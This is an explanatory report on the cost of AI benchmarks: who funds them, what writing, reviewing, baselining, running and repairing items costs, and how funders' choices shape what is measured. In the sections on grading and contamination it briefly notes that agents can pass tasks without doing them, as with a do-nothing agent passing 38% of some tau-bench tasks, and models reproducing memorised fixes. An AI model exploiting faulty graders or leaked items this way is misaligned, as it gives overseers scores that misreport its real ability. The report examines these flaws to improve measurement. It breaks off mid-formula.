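# Who pays for AI benchmarks, what they cost, and how funding shapes what is measured

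## What has to be paid for when an AI benchmark is made and used?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Each task, together with its answer or grading rule, is called an item. Developers (companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) publish benchmark scores when they release a model. Researchers use the scores to track progress, buyers use them to choose a product, and the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the tools for deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) adds the condition that a research community must have adopted the test as its shared way of comparing methods.

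Most benchmarks are free to download, but someone has to pay to build, run and renew them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks, 56 of which had public test data. Building costs come once, before any model has a score. Running costs recur with every model tested. Renewal costs, for repairing items and eventually replacing them, continue for as long as anyone wants to rely on the results. An imaginary benchmark of 100 coding tasks can show where each of these costs comes from.

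### Building the test

Someone first has to decide which ability the 100 tasks should measure, how the tasks represent that ability, and what a reader may conclude from a score. Most of the cost of this step is senior people's time. The team then needs items, each consisting of a copy of a software project, a written description of a fault in it, and a set of tests that the model never sees. Some of the tests fail until somebody fixes the fault. Others already pass and have to keep passing, in case the repair breaks something else. SWE-bench, an academic benchmark from 2023, works this way, using faults that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. Reusing this material is cheap because the people running those projects had already written the descriptions, fixes and tests for their own purposes.

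Checking the items uses up part of the saving. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench items, with three people labelling each. OpenAI dropped an item if any of the three saw a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of the items, most often because the tests might reject a correct repair. At that rate, a team that wants 100 tasks that pass would need to start with about 315 and budget for nearly 950 reviews. OpenAI concedes that its rule was probably too strict, and a looser one would require fewer candidates. But OpenAI later found that many flawed items had passed even the strict rule.

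A score of 60% means little without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people, usually paid experts, on the same tasks. If three programmers each attempt 100 coding tasks that take up to an hour, the baseline requires up to 300 hours of skilled work, and harder tasks take far longer. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, reports that the baseline for RE-Bench took 71 expert attempts, although the benchmark has only seven research-engineering tasks, each with an eight-hour limit. Many benchmark builders skip this step or do it inconsistently, which is one reason Akhtar and colleagues avoid human scores when they define whether a benchmark has worn out.

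Grading software is another cost. For coding tasks, it has to set up each project in a clean environment, apply the model's changes and run the tests. If the grading is faulty, a system can pass tasks without doing them. According to Hugging Face, an AI system that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Where no automatic test exists, the builders need human graders or a second AI model to act as judge. Grading then becomes a recurring cost, because somebody has to pay the judge for every model tested.

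The last expense is publication, with documentation, a licence and working code. Builders seem to economise at this stage. Of the 24 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues scored, 17 had no easy script for reproducing the original results, and 14 came without repeated runs or any statement of statistical uncertainty. The average score was 6.2 out of 15 for implementation, compared with 10.8 for design. Reuel and colleagues attribute the weaknesses to limited knowledge of good practice. A shortage of money late in a project would produce much the same pattern, and it isn't possible to tell from their scores which explanation is right.

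When the team publishes the benchmark, it must also decide what to keep secret. It could release 80 of the 100 tasks and keep the other 20 as a holdout set, meaning items (or just their answers) that developers don't get, so that someone can check the public results. This adds a running cost, because developers can't test their models on items they don't have, so whoever keeps the holdout set has to do the testing or arrange it. Many builders don't keep one. Hugging Face cites a review of 17 agent benchmarks in which seven had no holdout set and only five held out the right kind of task.

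### Running models on it

A language model by itself only produces text, but repairing software requires opening files, running programs and reacting to the results. A coding benchmark therefore usually tests an agent, which is a language model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold. One complete attempt by an agent at one task is called a rollout.

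Testers who want to know what a model can do have to try more than one scaffold, because the choice greatly affects the score. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in a smaller version of SWE-bench with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. Testers also have to repeat runs, because agents' results vary between them. Hugging Face cites a τ-bench result in which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured by consistency over eight runs. For the 100 coding tasks, testing ten models with two scaffolds and eight repeats takes 16,000 rollouts. Each rollout uses computing time or API credits, which are prepaid or donated use of a developer's model, priced by the amount of text the model reads and writes. In Hugging Face's survey, running one agent through one benchmark cost from under a dollar to nearly $10,000.

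Running a benchmark is getting cheaper for someone checking whether a cheap new model matches last year's leader, but more expensive for someone testing frontier models, the most capable at a given time. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how much text models used on three benchmarks. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year. Over the same period, the price of running whichever model was best at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models were larger and wrote out much longer chains of reasoning. The coding results are the least certain because they rest on only 21 price points.

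Some of the spending is duplicated. A developer runs the benchmark, an academic group repeats part of it, and an auditor and a journalist each pay for another round. Hugging Face complains that hardly any of them publish the detailed records that would let the next group skip the work.

### Repairing and replacing it

One of the two ways benchmarks wear out is contamination, the presence of benchmark items or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to showing students an exam beforehand. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw it. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem text word for word, for at least some tasks. The 100 coding tasks would face this risk from their first day if they came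 from public code. Writing tasks privately reduces the risk, but OpenAI calls this "resource-intensive".

A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. To measure this, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then compute exp(−R²). A value near 1 means the leaders are indistinguishable. By this measure, 29 of their 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. The count deserves some caution because it depends on how much weight the index gives to the size of the test. If the top five models on the 100 coding tasks scored between 84% and 90%, the index would be 0.85 (high saturation) under the study's default setting, which treats 100 items as if they were 10, but 0.20 (low saturation) if all 100 items were counted. Akhtar and colleagues report that fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks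 stay in the same category between those two settings, although the ranking from most to least saturated barely changes.

They also found that keeping the test data private made no detectable difference to saturation. Only four of the benchmarks were private, so the evidence is weak. The finding still makes sense, because models can improve even when the test data doesn't leak.

Repairing a benchmark means paying to check it again. OpenAI audited 138 items from its already screened set that a strong model kept failing. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and 59.4% of the items had material flaws. Replacing a benchmark sometimes helps only briefly. By OpenAI's account, the best pass rate on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, the successor it had recommended, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder reported that OpenAI then reviewed that benchmark too, found roughly 30%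 of the tasks broken and withdrew its endorsement.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect renewal to get more expensive as models improve. It defines the usefulness of a test item as φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the item has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it. The function φ peaks at zero, so an item separates models best when its difficulty matches the capability of the best models. An item that every model solves, or that none does, can't tell them apart. As c rises, old items become less useful and new ones have to be harder. Harder items need scarcer experts, so each replacement costs more, and under the paper's assumptions the cost rises at an accelerating rate. Renewal is then "not a one-time cost but an ongoing expenditure",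 tied to the speed of AI progress.

Esposito and Zhang assume the accelerating cost in this model rather than derive it. They support the assumption with pay data from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI work, where the hardest tasks earn the largest premiums. The data show that such experts are expensive now, but not how quickly the price of a good benchmark item rises as models become more capable.

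Paying for a harder test may also be a mistake. Hu (2026) re-scored existing runs from eight benchmarks in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* and traced much of the apparent saturation to pass/fail grading. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems, the contest scores separate the top ten agents, but all ten tie if graded only on whether they beat the median human. Finer grading would restore the differences without new items. This works best for tasks that produce a quantity, such as how much faster a program runs. It would help less with the 100 bug repairs, which either work or don't.

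Builders should eventually retire a benchmark by archiving the data, labelling it as retired and pointing users to an alternative. None of this is expensive, but someone must still be employed to do it. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) recommends writing the retirement plan when the benchmark is created and tracking versions, so that nobody compares scores from before and after a repair.

### Who pays, and what the money buys

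Four groups provide most of the money. Philanthropic funders make grants to academics and nonprofits, typically to build something new. Governments pay for shared evaluation software and for testing through public institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. AI developers build tests, commission others and run them on their own models. Commercial customers pay evaluation firms for private tests, data or rankings.

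Much of what goes into a benchmark never appears in any budget. Academics contribute salaried time that no benchmark grant covers, volunteers write items for co-authorship or out of interest, and developers donate API credits. The credits help, but they generally pay only for runs on the donor's own models. The table shows the usual pattern, which has many exceptions.

| Payer | Building | Running | Renewal |
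|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic funders | Grants for items, checking and baselines | First round of models, within the grant | Seldom, unless a new grant follows |
| Governments | Some tests, mainly of serious risks | Public institutes' tests of new models | Some, through institute budgets |
| AI developers | In-house and commissioned tests | Most runs on their own models | When they rely on the test themselves |
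| Commercial customers | Private tests made to order | Repeated testing of many models, through fees | For as long as the fees continue |
| Unpaid contributors | Academic time, volunteers' items | Donated API credits | Error reports, upkeep by the original team |

The gap in the top right corner results from how grants work. In late 2023, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) asked for proposals for agent benchmarks. It offered money for building them, API credits and other computing, over six months to two years. A benchmark may first need serious repair after the grant ends.

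The same call shows how a funder can determine what a benchmark measures. Open Philanthropy wanted to learn whether agents could soon replace professionals or cause large-scale destruction, so it accepted tasks that were costly to run and needed human graders. It ruled out tests of plain question answering, refusal of harmful requests, values, and fairness. It had reasons for these choices, but anyone with a good idea for a fairness benchmark had to find another funder. Esposito and Zhang point out that this kind of influence requires no tampering with scores, only choices about which abilities to test, which failures to leave out, and when to drop an unflattering item.

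A funder can also come to own the items, as OpenAI did with most of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The owner decides whether outsiders may see the items, license them or train on them. Independent evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build, need both access to the items and the money to run them. Hugging Face writes that "whoever can pay for the evaluation gets to write the leaderboard". Private firms such as Artificial Analysis do some of the testing that small academic groups can't afford, but they release only part of what they learn. To find out what models used to cost, Gundlach and colleagues had to piece together the model prices the firm had once listed from Internet Archive copies of its web pages.

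## What does it cost to write and maintain hard test items?

Prices for hard test items are easiest to find in mathematics, where benchmark builders have advertised openly for authors. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, offered $300 for the easiest acceptable problem and up to $1,000 for the hardest in *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, a job advert for what became FrontierMath. Applicants needed a PhD-level background in mathematics and some programming. Full-time authors also got $2,000 a month and had to review each other's problems. Epoch expected each of them to produce 30 to 100 problems in four to six months. The monthly pay therefore adds $80 to $400 per problem, so each accepted problem from a full-time author would have cost Epoch between $380 and $1,400.

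An author whose problem fails the criteria gets no bonus for it, so authors carry much of the cost of rejection themselves. Nova-Math, a benchmark project backed by the Korean government, also paid only for accepted questions, and its price list shows how steeply the price rises with difficulty. In 2025, Nova-Math's *A New Frontier-Level Math Benchmark* offered:

- $36 for a question at the level of an easy school contest
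- $72 for a national olympiad question
- $326 for one comparable to the hardest problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- $3,623 for a research-level problem that current AI can't solve

The price doubles at the first step, rises about 4.5-fold at the second and 11-fold at the third. Esposito and Zhang assume this kind of acceleration in their model of renewal costs. But these are the prices the project offered, and we can't tell from them how many top-tier problems it bought. A problem also stops qualifying for the top tier once a model can solve it, so the standard rises as models improve.

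Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, cost much less per question. The organisers offered a prize pool of $500,000, or $200 for each question in the final set, including the cost of rejected questions. The cost was low partly because of how they screened submissions. Contributors had to try each question on leading models first, and a question that the models answered correctly went no further. Graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback, and organisers and experts made the final decision (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Another reason is that the paper credits hundreds of question writers by name. Many academics will write a good question for a publication credit at least once, but it's less clear that they would do it every year for a replacement exam.

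### Estimates for whole benchmarks

Authors' fees don't include management, software or overhead. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists OpenAI as the client for developing FrontierMath but doesn't give the amount. An outside estimate posted on an online forum puts the total cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The low figure is $100,000 for a project lead plus $300 each for 1,000 problems. The high figure includes the same $100,000, $1,000 each for 1,000 problems, and $360,000 for three months of base pay for 60 full-time contractors. Adding 50% for overhead brings it to $2.19 million before rounding.

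This estimate is one person's arithmetic from job adverts, and some of the inputs look wrong. The figure of 1,000 problems matches Epoch AI's *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking*, an advert for a seven-month post at $200,000 a year. But that advert describes problems starting at high-school competition level, and FrontierMath ended up with 300 problems in its main set and 50 in a harder expansion. The high case also treats 60 contributors as full-time staff, although the advert for authors sought no more than three people. With 300 problems, the same formulas give a total cost of $190,000 to $1.14 million. The cost per problem rises from $400–$2,000 to about $630–$3,800 because the fixed costs are spread over fewer problems.

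The available estimate of the cost of reviewing tasks for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, is $566,296. It comes from *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* by Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), who built a cheaper alternative to GDPval. The paper starts from OpenAI's statement that an average of five people reviewed each task. For each occupation, it multiplies 30 tasks by five reviews, 109 minutes per review and the occupation's mean hourly wage, then adds up the results. The total is equivalent to $429 for each of 1,320 tasks, or about nine hours of reviewing per task at an average of $47 an hour.

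Wan and colleagues rate their confidence in this figure as low to medium. The 109 minutes is how long people took to review a model's answer to a task, not the task itself. The researchers also think the total is probably a lower bound, because it leaves out drafting and editing time. At the same average wage, each hour of drafting per task would add about $62,000. Tasks that OpenAI paid for and then discarded would add more.

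The estimate also assumes that experts work for their normal wage, but some evidence suggests they charge more. Esposito and Zhang analysed pay for over 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals on the recruiting platform micro1. On average, they earned 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was 35 to 50% in the top quarter by task difficulty and scarcity of credentials, and close to zero for routine tasks. Among people with similar credentials and experience in the same field, the premium was 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. Adding the average premium to the GDPval estimate would raise it to between $650,000 and $710,000.

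micro1 sells this labour, so it benefits if clients believe that expert judgment is scarce and worth paying for. The premiums also depend on what workers reported earning elsewhere, and they cover training work as well as evaluation. What the worker earns isn't the client's full bill either, since the platform needs its own margin. Even taken at face value, a premium of 50% can't explain why Nova-Math offered 100 times as much for its hardest questions as for its easiest. Most of that gap probably comes from the hours a hard problem takes, the number of failed attempts behind each success, and the small number of people who could write one at all.

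### Human baselines

Measuring human performance on a benchmark can cost as much as writing its items. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest Epoch held at MIT, where about 40 strong undergraduates and subject specialists, in eight teams, had four and a half hours to work on 23 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* had advertised $150 for each participant and a prize pool of $10,000, which comes to about $16,000, or roughly $700 per problem. The write-up of the results lists prizes of only $1,000, $800 and $400 for the winning teams, so either each team member received that amount or the total was nearer $6,000. Neither total includes staff time or the venue. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) reports a $70,000 grant that supported the contest and further testing of models.

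The contest produced a fairly imprecise baseline. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and at least one team solved 35%. No team had specialists in all four advanced topics, and the 23 problems had a different mix of difficulty from the full benchmark. Epoch puts the baseline for the full benchmark at "somewhere between 30-50%" but says its method of adjusting for difficulty may not be any good. A more precise estimate would have needed more specialists and more problems. At $700 per problem, covering all 300 in the main set would have cost about $210,000.

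Long tasks cost even more because some attempts produce nothing usable. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures how long its tasks take skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used 286 successful baselines from about 460 attempts by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. At an assumed $75 an hour before bonuses, one attempt at an eight-hour task costs $600. If only 286 in 460 attempts are usable, each usable result costs about $965. This somewhat overstates the cost, since METR left out some attempts only because they were on tasks outside the study.

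Setting a human baseline can cost money before anyone attempts a task. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, recruited 24 researchers for its baseline. It paid each one for 4 to 16 hours of reading about the field before they saw the full task. At $75 an hour, that reading would cost between $7,200 and $28,800. At least two experts then attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

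Low estimates usually depend on low wages and a single worker per task. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark of web agents that collect and organise information, has no controlled human baseline but estimates what one would cost. Its 110 tasks would take about three hours each, so hiring one person per task at $15 an hour would cost $4,950 before platform fees. With three people per task at $75 an hour, the total would be $74,250.

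### Repairing the items

Paying experts to write problems and check each other's work didn't keep errors out of FrontierMath. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch published a new version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Those 147 problems were 42% of the original 350. The hardest tier lost 7 of its 50 problems, and the other tiers lost 5 of 300.

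So few problems were removed that the cost of replacing them matters much less than the cost of finding and fixing the errors. Epoch says a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. If a human check took four hours at $75 an hour, checking all 350 problems would cost $105,000. That is about $310 for each problem still in the set, slightly more than the lowest fee for writing one. Checking only the 147 that needed attention would cost $44,100, so a cheap AI review that identifies the right problems is valuable. The actual cost isn't public. Epoch lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 work for OpenAI but doesn't give the amount.

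The value of the repair depends on how the benchmark is used. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. The corrections therefore gave little help to people choosing between models, but they showed that the old scores had understated how well AI can solve such problems. The corrected version was already close to saturation on the day it came out, when the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 87% on the main tiers and 88% on the hardest one.

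Epoch AI's newer benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, has a different kind of upkeep. It consists of unsolved math problems, each with a program (a "verifier") that checks proposed solutions. A contributor has to supply the verifier with documentation and test cases, an exact prompt, and an account of why the problem matters. Epoch AI says in a call for contributors on the 3Blue1Brown website that pay varies with the amount of work, which usually depends on how complicated the verifier is. Once somebody solves a problem, the published solution makes it useless as a test, so Epoch removes it and has to commission another to keep the set the same size.

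The benchmark grew from 14 problems to 50 by the end of July 2026, and Epoch AI says its main cost is paying mathematicians. Epoch AI also withdrew five problems during the year that it judged unsuitable. Two had verifiers that couldn't reliably recognise a correct solution, two turned out not to be important enough, and one may have had no solution small enough for the verifier to check. Builders who buy items like these can expect to lose some because they are faulty, as well as some because AI systems solve them.

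### Having models write the items

One way to save money is to have language models write the tasks. Wan and colleagues did this for 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations, with at least 50 items for each, and estimate the cost at under $1,000. That is less than 50 cents per item, compared with their estimate of $429 per item for GDPval. GPT-5-mini plays a worker with an invented job history and writes a request that the worker might send to a chatbot. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, checks that the request is realistic and contains enough information to answer. If the request fails, GPT-5-mini writes a less ambitious one.

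Some of the saving comes from not needing correct answers. A GDPval-style task needs experts who know what good work looks like. Wan and colleagues instead have a model judge whether each response is better or worse than one from a fixed reference model. This is much cheaper, but any blind spot the judge shares with the models being tested will distort the scores.

The cheap synthetic items rank models in roughly the same order as GDPval does, which is the main evidence that they work. The average rank correlation is 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. In most comparisons, the synthetic items also predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general capability benchmarks did. In a separate check on 20 work activities, rankings from the synthetic items correlated at 0.67 with rankings from real users' requests.

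This is decent evidence that such items can roughly rank models, but weaker evidence that the items for, say, accountants measure accounting. Wan and colleagues found that model rankings were similar across kinds of work, with a correlation of 0.86 between two groups of activities. But stronger models tend to do better at everything, so two tests can rank models similarly while measuring quite different things. The study also compared only ten models and left out some expensive frontier models, whose differences are the hardest to detect. Wan and colleagues consider GDPval's data better than their own. Its tasks can require tools, web searches and a finished product such as a legal brief, while theirs are limited to what a chatbot can do in text.

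Some generated items also have to be rejected, which raises the cost of each usable one. For *EnactToM* (2026), which tests whether AI agents in a simulated environment can keep track of what other agents know, generating one task cost $0.74. But it took about 13 attempts to get a task that passed all the automatic checks, so each usable task cost $9.70. That is still very cheap, partly because the environment is simulated, so software can verify much of what a human reviewer would otherwise have to judge.

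Professional work is harder to verify this way. The clearest example of what experts add comes from a benchmark that experts also wrote. *APEX-Agents* (2026) tests agents on banking, consulting and legal work, with tasks from professionals on the hiring platform Mercor. Experts did 96 of the tasks, a fifth of the total, from scratch, each working on tasks they had neither written nor reviewed. They found minor problems with the instructions, scoring or labels in 10% of those tasks, and the team then made the same kinds of fixes in the rest of the set. The experts took 1.37 hours per task on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70. At $75 an hour, their time would cost about $9,900, or $21 for each task in the benchmark. A check at that price seems worth doing whether people or AI models wrote the tasks.

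### A budget for 300 items

These prices are enough to work out a budget for a hypothetical benchmark of 300 expert-level questions. The assumed expert rate of $75 an hour is slightly more than the average wage in the GDPval estimate plus micro1's highest premium, and more than the $10,000 a month that Epoch expected a full-time problem author to earn. Writers would receive $650 per accepted item, the middle of Epoch's range. If half of all submissions fail the first review and 30 accepted items drop out before publication, the builders need 660 submissions to get 330 accepted items and publish 300.

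| Expense | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 330 accepted items at $650 | $214,500 |
| First review | 660 submissions, one hour each | $49,500 |
| Full review | 330 items, two experts, two hours each | $99,000 |
| Human baseline | 100 of the items, three experts, three hours each | $67,500 |
| Project lead | Seven months at $200,000 a year | $117,000 |
| Grading software | One engineer, four months at $150,000 a year | $50,000 |
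| One later repair | Two hours on each of 300 items, three more on the 120 with errors | $72,000 |
| Overhead | 20% of the above | $133,900 |
| **Total** | | **$803,400** |

The total is about $2,700 per usable item, around four times what the writer receives. The acceptance rates, review times and overhead are guesses, and a builder with good volunteers or a difficult subject could spend a very different amount. The budget leaves out the cost of running models on the finished test.

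Paying writers less would reduce the total only modestly. At $200 an item, as in Humanity's Last Exam, it would fall by 22%, to about $625,000. Even if the items were free, it would be $546,000, assuming they passed review as often as paid ones. Harder items could raise the total much more. At Nova-Math's top price of $3,623 per item, it would be just under $2 million, and that still assumes reviewers need only two hours to check a problem that only a few people in the world can solve.

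## What does it cost to run a benchmark on a model?

Testing one model on a finished benchmark costs:

tasks × repeats × (tokens × price + computing time + grading)

Multiplying tasks by repeats gives the number of rollouts, and the brackets contain the cost of one rollout. Tokens are chunks of text, usually a bit shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes. Developers charge for them by the million. Computing time is the time used on the machines the agent works on.

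The choice of model alone can change the cost of running a benchmark by a factor of more than 70. On *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that study natural hazards and other Earth systems, Claude Fable 5 used an average of 161,600 tokens per task. At $50 per million tokens, that is $8.08 per task. The full run cost $3,272, which implies 405 tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 used three times as many tokens at a tenth of the price per token, so its run cost $966. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $44 and scored slightly higher than Haiku, though well below Fable 5.

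These totals may be too high. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more* lists Fable 5's price as $50 for text it writes and $10 for text it reads. If EarthVerse's token counts include both, the real bill was smaller.

### Long runs and failed runs

Most of the cost of running an agent is for input tokens, the text the model reads. A language model keeps nothing in memory between calls, so the software running the agent resends the task history at every step. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on construction finance, running the 40 tasks five times each took 9.9 million input tokens, about 97% of the total, and 0.3 million output tokens. At Claude Opus 4.8's list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, that comes to $49.50 for input and $7.50 for output. The same volume of text costs less than $3 on open-weight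 models, which anyone can download and host.

If every step adds the same amount of text, a run that lasts twice as long costs about four times as much. A time or token limit therefore greatly affects the cost. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 tasks. The first hour accounted for 18% of the spending, the second for 31% and the third for 51%.

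The researchers stopped at three hours to save money. Stopping after one hour would have cut the cost by 82% and kept 58% of the solutions, but Tencent's hy4, which solves many tasks late, would have dropped from fourth place to ninth. Several of the researchers work at Tencent. The three-hour limit is easy to defend on other grounds, but limits set to save money can help or hurt particular models.

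Developers reduce the cost of rereading by storing ("caching") text that the model has already processed and charging less for it. OpenAI takes 90% off the price of cached input for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Li and colleagues left such discounts out of their estimates, which range from $285 for hy4 to $30,581 for GPT-6 Astra. The Astra estimate would fall to about $5,000 if 95% of the input came from the cache. Readers can't safely compare two published running costs without knowing how each treats cached text. Artificial Analysis only started reporting this in June 2026.

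Failed attempts usually cost more than successful ones, because the agent keeps going until it gives up or reaches a limit. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether models can write advanced mathematics in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its 3,069 runs cost $125,606. Failed runs averaged $57 and successful ones $28. Almost a quarter of the money went on 59 tasks that none of the nine models solved. A benchmark needs some unsolved tasks to stay useful as models improve, but they make it most expensive to run when it is new.

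### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The most detailed public accounts of agent testing come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), led by a team at Princeton University. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Earlier results were hard to compare because teams had used different scaffolds. HAL's shared software runs agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut testing time from weeks to hours. It also records the cost of every model call.

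In total, 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. That averages $494 for each of the 81 model-benchmark pairs, but many pairs were run more than once because the team tried several scaffolds or reasoning settings. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) later reported 242 runs costing about $46,000, or $190 each.

Costs vary widely around these averages. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $32. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks, because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as all their other runs combined.

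Higher spending often failed to raise accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, one scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and solved 40% of the tasks, while another with GPT-5 cost $171 and solved 42%. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard lists two agents tied at 9.2%, one costing $111 and the other $1.74. In both cases the models differ as well as the scaffolds, so the scaffolds don't account for the whole gap. Hugging Face cites a $22,000 study by Exgentic that found a 33-fold spread in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks and identified the scaffold as a major cause.

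Kapoor and colleagues also compared lower and higher reasoning settings for four models. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning left accuracy unchanged or reduced it. This is limited evidence because, with one run per setting and as few as 45 tasks, chance can move a score by several points, enough to hide a small gain. The high setting for the Anthropic models was also only 4,096 tokens, whereas Fable 5.1 at its highest setting averages 78,000 tokens per task in Artificial Analysis's tests. Across all the agents in the study, those that used more tokens tended to be more accurate on six of the nine benchmarks.

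Extra reasoning seems to help the 2026 models, with diminishing returns. According to Artificial Analysis, moving Fable 5.1 from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest raised its score on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, from 58 to 66, but the model wrote 11 times as much text. The final step, from the second-highest setting, added one point and raised the cost per task by 38%, from $2.72 to $3.76. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do has to pay for that last point, but a company choosing a model for everyday work probably doesn't.

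### PaperBench and the range of prices

Computing time and grading add little to the cost of running some benchmarks. *Video2World* (2026) tests coding agents that build interactive simulations from videos. Running nine methods on it cost about $9,700 in API fees, and evaluation took 286 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). Even at $2.50 an hour, which Hugging Face assumes for a more powerful GPU, those hours would cost $715.

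Grading can matter a great deal more. PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a judge model then checks the work against 8,316 criteria. Hugging Face's figures for an agent based on OpenAI's o1 model give the following bill for one attempt at each paper:

- Running the agent costs $400 per paper, or $8,000 for 20.
- Grading with a small judge model, o3-mini, costs $66 per paper, or $1,320.
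- Twelve hours per paper on a GPU at $1.50 an hour costs $18, or $360.

The total is $9,680, close to Hugging Face's rounded figure of $9,500. The judge costs about 16 cents per criterion. With o1 as the judge, grading would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for all the papers, twice as much as running the agent. OpenAI made a cheaper version that checks the code without running it. This halves the cost of the agent and cuts grading to $10 per paper, for a total of about $4,200, but it doesn't measure whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

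*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost, collected in June 2026, of running more recent models once through five software and assistant benchmarks. For three leading models, the cost ranged from $64 to $2,270. The table combines some of these figures with those from Hugging Face's survey, which mostly covers models from 2024 and 2025, and from the newer benchmarks above.

| Benchmark | One evaluation | Cost per model | Source |
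|---|---|---|---|
| CFAgentBench | 40 finance tasks, five times each | $0.78–$57 | CFAgentBench |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 customer-service tasks | $0.31–$180 | Hugging Face |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 software repairs | $715–$935 | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 of those repairs | $4–$1,600 | Hugging Face |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 software repairs involving images | $641–$2,270 | Shi and colleagues |
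| The Well | 80 training runs for one model design | About $2,400 | Hugging Face |
| GAIA | 165 questions for a general assistant | $7.80–$2,829 | Hugging Face |
| EarthVerse | 405 Earth-science tasks | $43–$3,272 | EarthVerse |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench | 20 papers | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| AutoformBench | 341 mathematics tasks | About $14,000 on average | AutoformBench |
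| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 77 tasks of up to three hours | $285–$30,581, without cache discounts | Li and colleagues |

The number of tasks in a benchmark does not reliably predict the cost of running it. Testing leading models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified repairs in 2026 cost less than the most expensive HAL run on 50 of them. The most expensive benchmarks in the table have long tasks or tasks that involve training a model.

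Shi and colleagues note that a team building an agent may run a benchmark dozens of times while adjusting its prompts, scaffold or model. Thirty runs of SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.5, at $760 each, would cost $22,800.

### What repeats buy

Most of these prices cover one attempt per task. An agent's results vary between runs, so a single attempt leaves the score uncertain. Repeating each task reduces that uncertainty, but not the uncertainty that comes from testing only a small sample of the possible tasks.

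Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks. A model always solves 15 of them, never solves another 15, and has an even chance on the remaining 20. Its expected score is 50%. The variance of the measured score is

B/n + W/(n × k)

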